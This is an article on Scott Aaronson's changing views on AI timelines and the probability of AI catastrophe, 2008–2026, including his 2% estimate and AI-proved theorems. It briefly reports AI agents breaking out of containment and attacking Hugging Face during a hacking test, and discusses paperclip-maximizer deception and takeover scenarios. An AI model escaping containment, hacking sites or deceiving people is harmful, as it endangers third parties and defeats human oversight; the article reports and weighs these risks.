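# Scott Aaronson on AI timelines and the probability of AI catastrophe, 2008–2026

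## Why Aaronson thought human-level AI was far off, 2008–2019

Scott Aaronson is a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin. He works on computational complexity, the study of how much time and memory computers need to solve different problems, and most of his research concerns what quantum computers could and could not do faster than ordinary ones. Filan (2023) introduced him on the podcast AXRP as a professor spending a year at the AI company OpenAI to work on the theoretical foundations of AI safety. Aaronson has written a blog, Shtetl-Optimized, since 2005. He guessed there in 2008 that human-level AI was centuries or millennia away, but in September 2026 he wrote that the Singularity had already started.

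An AI timeline is a person's expectation of when AI will reach a given level, such as human-level ability. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. The Singularity is a period in which machine intelligence changes the world faster than people can foresee or follow. An existential catastrophe is an event that kills all humans or permanently ruins humanity's future. A person's p(doom) is their probability that AI causes such a catastrophe, and it means little unless they specify which catastrophe and over what period. A person's timeline doesn't determine their p(doom), since someone may expect superintelligence in ten years and still expect it to go well. Aaronson's early writing on AI is mostly about timelines.

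### "The Singularity Is Far"

In *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that by about 2045 advances in AI, neuroscience and nanotechnology would let people upload their brains to computers and live forever. Aaronson responded on his blog with *The Singularity Is Far* (2008), which began with points of agreement. He would hesitate for about five seconds before pressing a button that would rid the world of loneliness, disease and death, but he would press it. He saw nothing wrong with using technology to overcome nature. If machines demanded their rights with originality, humor and wit, he thought people would have to grant those rights, even if the machines soon made humans obsolete.

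Aaronson disagreed with Kurzweil's forecast. Kurzweil plotted transistor density, the cost of DNA sequencing, the resolution of brain scans and much else on logarithmic scales, where exponential growth makes a straight line, and expected the lines to continue until they reached physical limits. Aaronson saw the same history as "a few fragile and improbable victories" that human malice and stupidity could still undo. He thought progress in transportation and energy had slowed. He was not convinced that the Singularity would come before 2045, "or even 2300", and if forced to guess, he expected human-level AI to take "a slog of many more centuries or millennia".

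Aaronson gave five reasons for not spending his life worrying about human-level AI. The one he ranked highest came from his work in complexity theory. Complexity theorists can state the P versus NP problem exactly (can a computer that quickly checks the answer to a puzzle always find the answer quickly too?) but have no idea how to solve it. They learn to ask which easier problem must be solved first, and to hedge when asked for a date for solving the harder one. Human-level AI seemed to him to be the same sort of problem.

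He added that a very distant goal may prove to be the wrong one as people get closer to it, for reasons nobody can name in advance. Most forecasts of the 21st century made before 1950 now look quaint. He also cited comparative advantage as a reason to work on other things, since other clever people were already thinking about the Singularity. The Doomsday Argument, which uses probability to estimate where in human history a person should expect to find themselves, made him somewhat pessimistic too. If civilizations typically grow exponentially and then destroy themselves, most people who ever live will live near the end.

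The remaining reason was his own experience with AI. At 12 he tried to write a BASIC program that would pass the Turing Test, but got stuck on the subroutine that had to understand the user's question. At Cornell he programmed soccer-playing robots, but learned little about intelligence from it. At Berkeley he started out in machine learning before quantum computing drew him away. These experiences left him with the impression that the field was making exciting progress but had a very long way to go. He thought a science could be healthy without being on course to reach its ultimate goal within anyone's lifetime.

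Aaronson also did not believe that a Singularity, if it came, would produce machines as incomprehensible to people as people are to dogs. Every computer above a fairly low threshold can simulate every other, only faster or slower. A mind running at ten thousand times human speed would be formidable, but by this reasoning a person could still follow what it did by replaying it in extreme slow motion.

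Aaronson thought that war, poverty, disease and climate change needed attention in the meantime, and that spreading the Enlightenment to the 98% of the world it had not reached was a reasonable step before uploading human brains.

### The replies

The economist Robin Hanson replied on the blog Overcoming Bias in *Aaronson on Singularity* (Hanson, 2008). He conceded most of Aaronson's points: hand-coded AI looked very hard and far off, AIs would be comprehensible, and their arrival need not cure poverty or despotism. But he wrote that what people would prefer to happen first has no bearing on what will happen first. He thought AI would probably arrive within about half a century through whole brain emulation, scanning a human brain in enough detail to run it as software. He argued that something so likely and so powerful deserved more attention than Medicare's finances or even global warming.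 He also rejected ignorance as a reason to neglect the subject, because study could reduce that ignorance, and he thought few good academics studied it mainly because most of them found it silly.

Hanson's half century runs to about 2058, so it is too early to call the date wrong, though the advances that later changed Aaronson's mind came from neural networks rather than brain scans. His point about preferences holds regardless of how human-level AI is built. The argument for finishing the Enlightenment first concerns priorities and isn't evidence about when human-level AI will arrive.

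A commenter on Hanson's post complained that Aaronson had given no justification whatsoever for his "centuries." That is a little harsh, but mostly right. Comparative advantage is a reason for a quantum computing theorist to stick to quantum computing. The Doomsday Argument, if it works, concerns how long civilization will last. The analogy with P versus NP supports having no estimate rather than a large one. Only his memories of AI research concern how much progress was still needed, and they are only one former student's impression of the field.

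Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was already writing about the dangers of superintelligent AI, made the same complaint more sharply in the comments on Aaronson's post. He said Aaronson was confusing ignorance of how to build AI with knowledge that it was hard and distant. He wrote that heavier-than-air flight and atomic energy had looked fifty years off or impossible both when they were a hundred years away and when they were five years away.

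Aaronson replied that he was claiming no such knowledge, just making a probabilistic guess, and he disputed the history. He said physicists in the 1930s understood quite early that a bomb was possible if somebody turned a whole country into a uranium-enrichment factory, but did not foresee that the United States would do it. He suspected that the real disagreement was over Yudkowsky's phrase "AI's key". Aaronson expected no such key, and thought AI resembled cancer or climate change, a problem with "a million little keys" that open doors onto more little keys.

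Yudkowsky was right that when people don't know how to solve a problem, its apparent difficulty is very weak evidence of when it will be solved. Aaronson came closer on whether AI needed a single key insight. In *On being wrong about AI* (Aaronson, 2023), he noted that no revolutionary insight of the sort Yudkowsky seemed to expect had turned up, and that the progress came from making neural networks bigger. That doesn't look much like a million little keys either. If anything, it resembles Aaronson's own story about the atomic bomb, in which physicists knew roughly what to do but misjudged how much anyone would spend on doing it.

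The objection that has held up best came from a commenter named William Newman, who argued from hardware. He thought a learning system as powerful as an infant's brain might need a design no more complicated than the Unix operating system, judging by the number of genes that lay out the brain. He also argued that useful designs had usually followed within about a decade of affordable hardware, and by one well-known estimate, hardware to match the brain was itself about a decade off. Together, these estimates implied human-level AI by around 2028. Each step was loose, but Newman at least made an argument about dates, which Aaronson's post hardly did.

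Aaronson gave some ground after another commenter, Michael Vassar, pressed him on the "slog". He restored a phrase he had cut from his first draft, allowing for "the obvious potential for black swans along the way". He then explained that his estimate of centuries assumed no surprise that changed the terms of the question, and that this was "far from a safe assumption". The caveat weakens the forecast a great deal, because Aaronson estimated how long AI would take if nothing unexpected happened but not how likely the unexpected was.

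### Uncertainty in the exponent

Yudkowsky and Aaronson continued the argument the following year in a video conversation, which Aaronson posted as *My diavlog with Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2009). By his later account, Aaronson said that he knew of no principle that ruled out superhuman AI, but that his "uncertainty was in the exponent" and that, for all he knew, it might take thousands of years. He insisted on this when Yudkowsky was incredulous.

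The phrase means that the wait is 10ˣ years, where x is unknown. Aaronson gave no weights, but if, for illustration, x is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3, then human-level AI is equally likely to arrive in 10, 100 or 1,000 years. The median wait is 100 years, but the 1,000-year case raises the average to 370. Somebody who holds this view can truthfully say "it might take a thousand years", but must also accept a one-in-three chance that human-level AI arrives in ten.

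Someone who expects AI in 1,000 years, give or take 200, gives the next few decades practically no chance, but someone who is uncertain about the exponent can't dismiss them. If the probability is spread evenly over exponents between 1 and 3 (10 to 1,000 years), AI has about a 24% chance of arriving within 30 years and about 35% within 50. Extending the upper end to 10,000 years still leaves about 23% for the first 50.

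The position Aaronson described in 2009 was, at least as stated, more open to near-term AI than his 2008 guess, but readers still took him to be predicting a late date. One commenter under the 2009 post was astonished at "more then 1000 years" and asked what human intelligence does that computers would not be doing within 20 years. Aaronson answered, "Write your comment." His joke implied that computers would still be unable to write such a comment in 2029, but language models could do so well before then. Three years after the post, another commenter recalled his estimate as 5,000 years.

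The listeners had some excuse, because Aaronson drew the same practical conclusions as someone who expected AI to arrive late. He has since attributed his mistake to demanding proof only from people who predicted dramatic change.

### What the long timeline meant for safety research

Aaronson accepted that superintelligence was possible and could be dangerous, even though he thought human-level AI was far off. In *Enough with Bell's Theorem. New topic* (Aaronson, 2012), he agreed that building Yudkowsky's paperclip maximizer, an imagined superintelligence whose only goal is to turn matter into paperclips, would likely doom humanity. When a reader asked whether complexity theory posed any barrier to an AI that kept improving itself, he could see none, because simple programs can rewrite their own code, copy themselves and simulate far more complicated programs. The only limits he felt able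 to discuss were physical ones, such as a maximum of roughly 10⁶⁹ quantum bits per square meter of surface, and an AI could far surpass humans long before reaching them.

He doubted that anyone could usefully prepare so early. In comments in 2008, he asked how people could know how to prepare for the Singularity if it was many centuries off, or whether their preparations would do more harm than good. He accepted that the answer depended on how soon it would come. In 2009 he wrote that being "really, really obsessed" with the Singularity was sensible for anyone who believed that it was near and that present actions had a real chance of shaping it.

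Aaronson was willing to hear the researchers out, and in October 2013 he invited Yudkowsky to speak at MIT, where he then taught. More than 200 people came. In *Three things that I should've gotten around to years ago* (Aaronson, 2013), he called the talk "basically excellent". Part of it dealt with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, although both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Here the players were programs that could read each other's source code and look for a mathematical proof of what the other would do before choosing. Yudkowsky then discussed a program designed to prove its successor safe before building it. The program can do this if it reasons in a stronger mathematical system than its successor, but if the two are equally strong, the proof is obstructed by the limits Gödel found on what a system can prove about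 itself. Yudkowsky regarded that problem as unsolved.

Aaronson enjoyed the mathematics but remained skeptical of the worldview behind it. If one accepted that AI had gone from nothing to the level of a lizard in half a century, he wrote, it made perfect sense to expect it to reach the level of a dog, a monkey and a human fairly soon. He gave this as an example of a premise that other people held.

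Aaronson gave the fullest statement of his position from this period in an interview with the journalist John Horgan, Scientific American's *Scott Aaronson Answers Every Ridiculously Big Question I Throw at Him* (2016). He said the Singularity was possible but probably not among the ten things that kept him awake at night. Humanity would probably need to deal with global warming, shortages of fresh water and "nuclear-armed theocrats" first. He also argued that people master things through trial and error, whereas the Singularity was supposed to allow only one try. Research on friendly AI might even backfire, he said, by uncovering the secrets of AI too early or giving the world a false sense of security, and he had neither rigorous mathematics nor data to tell whether it was.

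By then Aaronson had stopped giving estimates in centuries. He thought his friends' timescales for human-level AI were "on the aggressive side", but he had no alternative timescale he was more confident in, nor even a probability distribution. He conceded that if people had to get something right within ten years, they would have no choice but to try. The argument against acting therefore depended on short timelines being improbable enough to ignore, and without a distribution he had no basis for saying they were.

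Aaronson had also come quite close to anticipating the method that would prove him wrong. In the 2012 discussion, he observed that the founders of AI had looked for a key and disdained statistical methods, which feed huge bodies of text, such as the web, to learning algorithms on powerful computers. He thought the evidence grew stronger every year that the people looking for a key were "on the wrong side of history". In 2014, he recalled in 2023, it struck him that training a chatbot on all the text on the internet ought to produce something vastly better than Eugene Goostman, a chatbot he considered little more than a new version of the 1960s program ELIZA. He wondered why the experts weren't already trying this, and assumed they had a good reason he didn't know.

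## How Aaronson's timeline shortened, 2020–2026

Aaronson changed his mind about AI during the pandemic. In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, a neural network trained to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. By his own account, Aaronson "updated, hard" once he saw evidence that a revolution in generative AI was imminent. Commenters on his blog told him that GPT-3 was just a "stochastic parrot", a program that strings likely words together without understanding them, and that nothing interesting had changed since the 1960s chatbot ELIZA. In 2022 he took a two-year position at OpenAI.

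Aaronson shortened his timeline because he saw a working system. He had heard Hanson's and Yudkowsky's arguments more than a decade earlier, but they had not made him expect human-level AI any sooner.

### Defense and admission

In December 2023, people who thought an AI catastrophe was likely were ridiculing Aaronson on Twitter for the 2009 conversation in which he said human-level AI might take thousands of years. He answered them in *On being wrong about AI*. He wrote that he had been wrong not to consider more seriously that AI might start to alter civilization within a decade. He then offered a defense of his younger self.

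Yudkowsky had not expected the advances to come from scaling, which means improving neural networks by adding computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). Few people, even among AI experts, had foreseen how far neural networks would advance after about 2012. Kurzweil was an exception, but he dated his predictions so precisely that Aaronson doubted he had any sound method. Even with hindsight, Aaronson knew of no principle he should have used to predict the progress, because nobody can yet calculate which abilities will emerge at which scale. Misha Belkin, a machine learning theorist, went further in the comments, recalling that under the theory of the time, such progress had seemed impossible with any method in the foreseeable future.

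Aaronson then admitted that he had been wrong to put the burden of proof only on people who predicted dramatic change. He thought most of the world had made the same mistake about COVID in early 2020. He concluded that nobody should use ignorance as an excuse to default to "the guess that everything will stay basically the same".

Aaronson's defense and his admission are mostly compatible. He defends himself against the charge that he should have predicted the boom, and he admits that, when he couldn't predict it, he acted much as if he expected AI to arrive late. The lack of any predictive principle strengthens the admission, because without one he also had no grounds for thinking that AI was far off.

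Aaronson rejected Kurzweil's date of 2045 because he thought the method behind it was unsound, but he treated thousands of years as plausible without requiring a method for that estimate. He admits to this error a few paragraphs later. A bad method made Kurzweil's forecast poor evidence for 2045, but that didn't make it evidence for a later date. Peter Norvig, co-author of a standard AI textbook, took a different approach in the comments. He too thought some of Kurzweil's predictions rested on little more than the hope that exponential curves would continue. But many of Kurzweil's earlier predictions had come true, more than Norvig's own had, so Norvig trusted Kurzweil's forecasts over his own.

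Aaronson also wondered whether he should stop making predictions altogether. It is hard to see how that would help, because someone who stops predicting still has to choose what to work on and what to tell students, and will usually choose as if the world will stay much the same.

Aaronson did not replace his old guess with a new date. Many of his academic colleagues expected language models to plateau when they ran out of internet text to learn from. These colleagues said the models might automate most white-collar work but would never produce fundamentally new ideas, as the most creative humans do. Aaronson wrote that he didn't know whether they were right.

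### How far scaling goes

A few weeks later, he gave the evidence for scaling more fully in *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, a talk at a Florida conference on the mind. He said that GPT-2 had struggled with grade-school mathematics, while GPT-3.5 could do most of that but struggled with undergraduate material. GPT-4 could probably pass most undergraduate mathematics and science courses at top universities, but struggled with the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for high-school students. The models differed most in computing power and training data. He added that people in 1999 would have laughed at anyone who claimed that the ideas needed to build a machine that converses in English already existed.

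He then asked how far the sequence would continue. He thought computing power could grow by at least a few more factors of ten before energy costs became prohibitive, and training data by a few more before the public internet ran out. Better algorithms would probably have the same effect as several more. He described several possible futures rather than giving a date for human-level AI. Progress might fizzle, leaving better and better versions of GPT-4 that nobody ever turned into stable autonomous agents. Or it might continue until AI was to humans as humans are to chimpanzees, which might or might not end in disaster. He remarked that people in AI safety are always asked to see decades ahead, while the best he had managed was a few months, when he realized in 2022 that students would use language models to cheat.

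Aaronson made a bolder but narrower prediction, which he called the Aaronson Thesis. He claimed that AI built on the current paradigm would match or beat the best humans within "a matter of years" at any game or contest that has suitably objective rules, offers an AI enough examples of play, and was not designed specifically to tell humans from machines. He had bet his friend Ernie Davis $100 that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2026. The thesis leaves open whether objective contests cover everything people care about.

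One of the talk's illustrations was a joke he had made with ChatGPT's help. ChatGPT added that it was just kidding and that the Riemann Hypothesis was still open.

### "No backsies"

Before the bet ended, AI was solving problems that no human had solved. In early September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem asks whether a flow that starts out smooth can break down after a finite time. The solution proves that it can, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. An OpenAI model checked the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify each step. OpenAI spent at least about $15 million on computing. Human mathematicians also contributed a good deal,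 since the proof built on an approach that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed, and a dispute broke out over who else deserved credit.

Aaronson responded on September 15 with *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026). He recalled that twenty years earlier, he and other skeptics used to say that a superintelligence would not emerge from a hacker's basement without warning. They said people would first see AI agents breaking out of containment and conspiring to hack websites, and AI solving major mathematical problems, perhaps even Millennium Problems, and that would be the time to panic. Since these things had now happened, he described his view as the skeptical position of 2006 updated for late 2026, and wrote it as three lines of capital A's.

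Aaronson wrote that the Singularity "has already started" but is "wildly unevenly distributed". He still unloaded the dishwasher, but he expected that nobody would ever again need him to prove a theorem. He thought that if he had seen the news of the past few weeks twenty years earlier, he would have agreed that it looked like the beginning of a Singularity.

The test is a good guard against moving the goalposts, which Aaronson had complained about in the 2024 talk. People once treated chess as the summit of human thought, then switched to Go when a computer beat the world chess champion, and then to the Olympiad. But chess is also a reason for caution about the test. Someone in 1960 might well have taken a computer beating the world champion as a sign that general machine intelligence had arrived, and would have been wrong, because chess turned out not to require it. A result can pass the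 test because it is the start of a Singularity, or because people twenty years ago misjudged what the result would require. Aaronson also wrote his list of warning signs in 2026, when he already knew which had appeared, and his stated reasons for doubt in 2008 had nothing to do with missing warning signs.

Still, at least some of the signs Aaronson listed count as evidence. They come from two quite different activities, and few computer scientists in 2006 expected to see either in their careers. He wrote that Yudkowsky had been right about what the greatest challenge of their lifetimes would be, and that believing in it now required only reading the front page. He was conceding the point about AI's importance and timing, but he left open how likely a catastrophe is.

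### The Mathocalypse

On October 6 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results at once, on the advice of a group that included the mathematician Timothy Gowers and the physicist Edward Witten. *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Aaronson's account of the results, opened with his nine-year-old son telling Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, that a robot had solved the problem she had worked on for her whole career. The problem was the Unique Games Conjecture, which Moshkovitz had been trying to prove for as long as Aaronson had known her. The conjecture implies that, for many optimization problems, no efficient algorithm can find even a slightly better approximation than the standard technique does.

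He had a personal interest in several of the other results. One answered a question about building quantum operations that he and Greg Kuperberg had posed in 2007, and the answer was the opposite of what most experts had expected. Another nearly solved a problem that had been a favorite of his since 1998, about the advantage of quantum computers over classical ones. Aaronson wrote on *Shtetl-Optimized* that any one of the results he listed could have been the "result of the year" in its area.

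Almost nobody understood the proofs yet. Moshkovitz texted Aaronson that the Unique Games paper was so badly written that no one could read it without AI help, and that its citations were often irrelevant. To get a usable statement of one central component, she had to ask an OpenAI model to combine claims scattered through the paper. She also told him that the proof introduced a completely new kind of code, which she called "alien craziness".

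A month later, AI proved a conjecture that Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had posed in 2009. It implies that quantum computers offer no dramatic speedup on yes-or-no questions about random data, when speed is measured by how much of the data a computer must look at. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), he wrote that open problems were "dropping like flies" and that he could no longer post about each one.

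### From "who knows?" to "not far"

At a dinner on November 19, someone asked Aaronson whether AI was still several years from proving the Riemann Hypothesis. The hypothesis implies that the number of primes up to any given point stays about as close to its expected value as it would if primes occurred at random. Aaronson told the questioner not to be sure of such things anymore, since AI had already proved a weaker version with most of the same consequences. He woke the next morning to news that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had used the company's models to prove a generalized form of the hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of Lean.

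In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Aaronson bet that the proof would stand. He noted that Lean has had bugs, but that nobody had yet had to retract an AI result that came with a Lean certificate, while several without one had failed. He expected human mathematicians to need years to work out the ideas themselves. At the end of the post, while discussing a leak at home, Aaronson tells his wife that many of the smartest people he knows expect recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds ever better AI, and the end of the known world in 12 to 18 months. She replies that they should still fix the leak. Aaronson did not say that he shared the 12-to-18-month estimate.

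Three days after the Riemann proof, Anthropic and then OpenAI proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP that complexity theorists had regarded since the late 1970s as a warm-up for it. The result concerns the permanent, a quantity computed from a grid of numbers by the same formula as the determinant but with no minus signs. Computing the determinant takes fairly few additions and multiplications, and the new proofs show that the permanent takes far more. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 24, 2026), Aaronson asked whether a proof of P ≠ NP itself would come the next day, the next month or in a year, and answered, "Who the hell knows?"

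The next day he felt "in my bones, for the first time ever," that such a proof was not far. Overnight, he wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), OpenAI had settled how fast computers can multiply matrices. The schoolbook method for multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices takes about *n*³ steps, and one of the October results had brought the exponent down to 9/4. Now a second proof showed that no method can get it below 9/4. The second proof shocked Aaronson more, because he had never expected proving that the exponent must be above 2 to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP. Both require showing that no algorithm can do better than a certain limit, and complexity theorists had made little progress on such questions for decades.

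In 2008 he had compared human-level AI to P versus NP, a problem for which experts learn not to predict a solution date. In November 2026 he still gave no date, but he expected to see the problem solved. He wrote that the past week was very much what he had always imagined the beginning of an AI singularity would "look and feel like". He hoped it would "merely" be a singularity for the part of the world that deals with hard mathematical problems.

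Aaronson, who follows the field professionally, could not predict from one evening to the next morning what would be proved, and AI companies were uploading proofs faster than anyone could read them. By December 4, he was writing matter-of-factly of "our post-superhuman-theorem-prover world" in his introduction to a guest post on his blog, and asking colleagues how one of their main conferences should adapt to it.

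### Newport's objection

Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, drew the opposite conclusion about superintelligence that September. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport (2026) answered Anthropic employees who had said publicly that the kind of AI they were building could kill billions of people within years. He replied that nobody knows how to build superintelligent machines or whether they are possible. If they are, he wrote, they are "many, many key technical innovations away", and scaling language models won't be nearly enough. He dismissed recursive self-improvement as an idea futurists had been peddling since the 1960s, which let them discuss science fiction without engaging with technical details.

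Newport also had an explanation for agents that break out and hack websites, as OpenAI's agents had done that summer when they attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. He said OpenAI took a common technology, added dangerous features, removed restrictions and released the agents into a poorly secured environment because it wanted a good score on a hacking test. He compared this to putting experimental self-driving cars on an interstate in the hope that one would avoid crashing long enough to win a contest. He expected more such "cyber mayhem" rather than extinction. He may well be right that negligence let the agents out, but that reveals little about how capable they were.

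His essay appeared five days before *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* and does not discuss the mathematics. It does not name the missing innovations, so its case for a long wait rests mostly on nobody knowing how to build such a system. Yudkowsky's 2008 criticism of Aaronson also applies to this essay, as does Aaronson's 2023 criticism of himself.

The autumn's proofs count against the version of the skeptical view that Aaronson's colleagues held in 2023, which was that language models could only recombine old ideas. Moshkovitz, who knew the Unique Games problem as well as almost anyone, found something entirely new in the AI's proof. The results also ranged across number theory, geometry, analysis and computer science, so a trick that suits only one field can't explain them.

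They are weaker evidence about superintelligence in general, which would have to extend far beyond mathematics. Mathematics is close to an ideal case of the Aaronson Thesis. A computer can check a finished proof without human judgment, so a company can let its models keep trying for as long as it is willing to pay. A diplomat or a doctor gets fewer attempts and may wait years to learn whether a decision was right.

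Even in mathematics, proving theorems is only part of the work. In *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026), the mathematician David Bessis quoted Bill Thurston's remark that mathematics produces clarity and understanding, not theorems by themselves. By that standard, the Unique Games paper was a poor piece of mathematics, even if it was correct. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) argued similarly that a "post-human Singularity" had not arrived, because people still set the agenda, supplied the initial strategies and had to make sense of the results.

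It isn't clear how long that will remain true. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #196* that within a week of the Riemann proof, Anthropic had used its model Claude to cut it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. A shorter proof is not always clearer, but people could hope to study 76,000 lines. On December 4, Aaronson introduced a guest post by Mark Braverman, *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (2026), about deciding which mathematics is interesting and worth doing. Aaronson called this role a final stronghold for human mathematicians. People could choose to keep it even if AI became better at it, so their keeping it would be weak evidence of what AI can or can't do.

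Whether AI's success in mathematics spreads may depend on how closely AI research resembles mathematics. Much of that research can also be scored by whether a new training method improves a model's results. But testing a method can require training a large model, which is slow and expensive, and each improvement may cost more than the last. In the comments on Aaronson's post *Situational Awareness*, a reader named James Cross asked how anyone knew that the cost of additional intelligence would not rise exponentially at some point, if it hadn't already. Aaronson answered, "You're right, we don't know."

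## The probabilities Aaronson has given for AI catastrophe

Aaronson first used the number 2% to describe how large a risk of existential catastrophe he might accept, though people often cite it as his estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe. In *Should GPT exist?*, a post of February 22, 2023, he imagined a GPT-7 or GPT-8 able to prove P ≠ NP or explain what came before the Big Bang, and asked readers to be honest about whether they would like to find out. He defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe the person would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions, as far as they have answers. He confessed that his own "might be as high as 0.02".

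The second commenter pointed out that a tolerance of 2% favors going ahead only if the actual risk is lower than that. The commenter didn't think anyone could reasonably put the risk below 30%, and asked whether Aaronson could at least name a lower bound.

### From a tolerance to an estimate

The following month, Aaronson wrote in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* that some readers had taken his Faust parameter for an estimate of the risk, although he had never said it was one, and that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had asked why he believed the probability was "merely" 2%. He then gave a probability of "around 2%" that the race to build generative AI would play a central causal role in the extinction of humanity. He gave a similar probability, "maybe even a higher one", that the race would play such a role in saving humanity. On balance, he favored continuing AI research with extreme caution.

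From March 2023, the number was both the risk of catastrophe Aaronson would tolerate and his estimate of that risk. Evidence can correct an estimate, while a tolerance depends on how much a person values the potential reward. Someone with Aaronson's tolerance should want the research stopped if they put the risk at 30%, but should be fairly relaxed if they put it at 0.1%.

The difference matters because someone who hears only "2%" can't tell whether a critic disagrees with Aaronson about values or about facts. A commenter named Tom Bouely disagreed about values, calling a Faust parameter of 0.02 "absolutely insane" and asking whether Aaronson would bet his children's lives at those odds. Aaronson replied that the answers might let his children live for millions of years, or save them from whatever would otherwise have killed them. He added that Mowshowitz had found the tolerance fine or even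 low, and had objected only that the real risk was much higher, which is a disagreement about facts.

Having the same number for both also makes the case for going ahead look simpler than it is, because the bargain in the definition guarantees the answers and AI research doesn't. The chance that AI would prevent extinction doesn't settle whether to go ahead either. Suppose, for illustration, that humanity has a 10% chance of extinction without AI, and that AI would prevent extinction in 2% of possible futures and cause it in another 2%. The total risk stays at 10%, and the decision depends on everything else AI might do.

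Aaronson's 2% estimate was also imprecise, as he mostly admitted. He told a commenter, dankane, that he was "far from" especially confident, and that his reasons only lowered the probability of catastrophe until he couldn't say how it compared with the chance that AI saves the world. Dankane replied that this came nowhere near justifying 98% confidence. Aaronson set no period for the 2%. He came closest when he told another reader that he couldn't claim "99% or whatever" confidence that the doom scenario wouldn't happen in his or his children's lifetimes.

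He told a third reader that he was assuming, for the post, that AI would eventually far exceed humans, which he did not claim to know. It is therefore unclear whether 2% was the overall chance of extinction or the chance if superintelligence arrives. If he had thought superintelligence had a 50% chance of arriving and was the only way AI could cause extinction, an overall 2% chance would mean a 4% chance once it arrived.

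### What counts as doom

In *On being wrong about AI*, Aaronson wrote that he had once given a probability of about 2% to "the classic AGI-doom paperclip-maximizer-like scenario" (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly whatever a human mind can). The critics who ridiculed him on Twitter in December 2023 also objected that 2% was too low. A paperclip maximizer would learn human psychology and moral philosophy well enough to deceive people, then take the iron from their blood to make paperclips, and it could do this without hating anyone. One commenter on the March post compared this to humans driving other species extinct without malice, by destroying their habitats because they wanted the land for something else.

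Aaronson said he had a "much higher" probability for an existential catastrophe in which AI played any causal role, but he gave no number. In March he had said that even before AI, he gave a "way higher than 2%" chance to an existential catastrophe in the coming century, from nuclear war, runaway climate change or the collapse of ecosystems. He also expected AI to be part of everything people did from this decade on. If so, AI will be involved in nearly any catastrophe, and the higher probability mostly reflects his pessimism about other dangers.

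The December account of the 2% doesn't quite match the March one. In March the figure covered any extinction in which the AI race played a central part, but in December it covered only scenarios like the paperclip maximizer, which he called "just one class of scenario among many". Both probabilities can be around 2% only if the other routes to extinction through AI add very little, and nothing else he wrote suggests he thought so. He probably didn't mean the figure to be precise enough for this comparison.

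Aaronson said that a firm prediction would first require working out what it means for AI to play a "critical causal role". His example was the 2016 American election. He thought it plausible that Donald Trump would have lost without Facebook's recommendation algorithm, which is a form of AI. By one common test, a cause is anything without which the event would not have happened, and Facebook's algorithm may pass. But in a close election a great many other things pass too, and most people wouldn't call Facebook the most important of them. A commenter named Sandro disputed even the weaker claim, arguing that Facebook's political ads had mostly reached Republicans who were already voting for Trump, and that coverage in the mainstream media dwarfed them. (Aaronson's claim was about the algorithm rather than the ads.)

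That argument was about an event people could study for years afterward. Aaronson imagined that on humanity's last day the internet would fill with essays on whether to blame AI or capitalism, and on whether a president, a dictator or an AI adviser had really decided to launch the missiles. A nuclear war started on an AI's bad advice counts as an AI catastrophe if AI only has to be a necessary cause, but might not if AI has to be the main cause, so two people who agree on the chance of such a war could still report very different p(doom)s.

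Aaronson and the computer scientist Boaz Barak described a wider range of outcomes in *Five Worlds of AI* (April 2023). In AI-Fizzle, progress stalls. In Futurama, AI changes life about as much as the industrial revolution did, mostly for the better, and remains a tool. AI-Dystopia has similar technology, but governments and companies use it for surveillance and to entrench their power. In the last two worlds, AI improves itself without human help and takes over. It is benevolent in Singularia and kills everyone in Paperclipalypse.

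Only Paperclipalypse ends in extinction, but an AI-Dystopia that nobody could ever escape would also be an existential catastrophe. Someone who thought such a dystopia likely could therefore have a high p(doom) but give extinction a low probability.

### The geometric mean

In the same December post, Aaronson said he had reached 2% by "a rigorous Bayesian methodology". He took the geometric mean of about 50%, which his rationalist friends might consider sane, and about 0.1%, which all his other friends might consider sane if they would entertain the question at all. He wrote that this ensured both camps would sneer at him equally.

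The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product, here √(0.5 × 0.001), or about 2.2%. It is the midpoint in terms of ratios. The rationalists' figure is about 22 times his, and his is about 22 times the other friends', so by that measure the sneering would be equal.

Other ways of averaging the same two opinions give different answers. The arithmetic mean is about 25%. Forecasters sometimes average odds instead of probabilities. The two opinions, 50% and 0.1%, are odds of 1 to 1 and 1 to 999. The geometric mean of those odds is about 1 to 31.6, or a probability of 3.1%.

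The method Aaronson named, the geometric mean, also gives inconsistent results depending on whether it is applied to the probabilities of doom or of survival. Applied to his friends' probabilities of doom, 50% and 0.1%, it gives 2.2%. Applied to their probabilities of survival, 50% and 99.9%, it gives about 71%, which leaves a 29% chance of doom. Taking the geometric mean of the odds avoids this, because it gives 3.1% for doom and 96.9% for survival.

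The low figure also affects Aaronson's estimate more than it seems to. If his other friends had said 0.01% instead of 0.1%, his estimate would have dropped from 2.2% to 0.7%, while the arithmetic mean would hardly have moved. Yet by his account, these friends might not have thought about the question at all.

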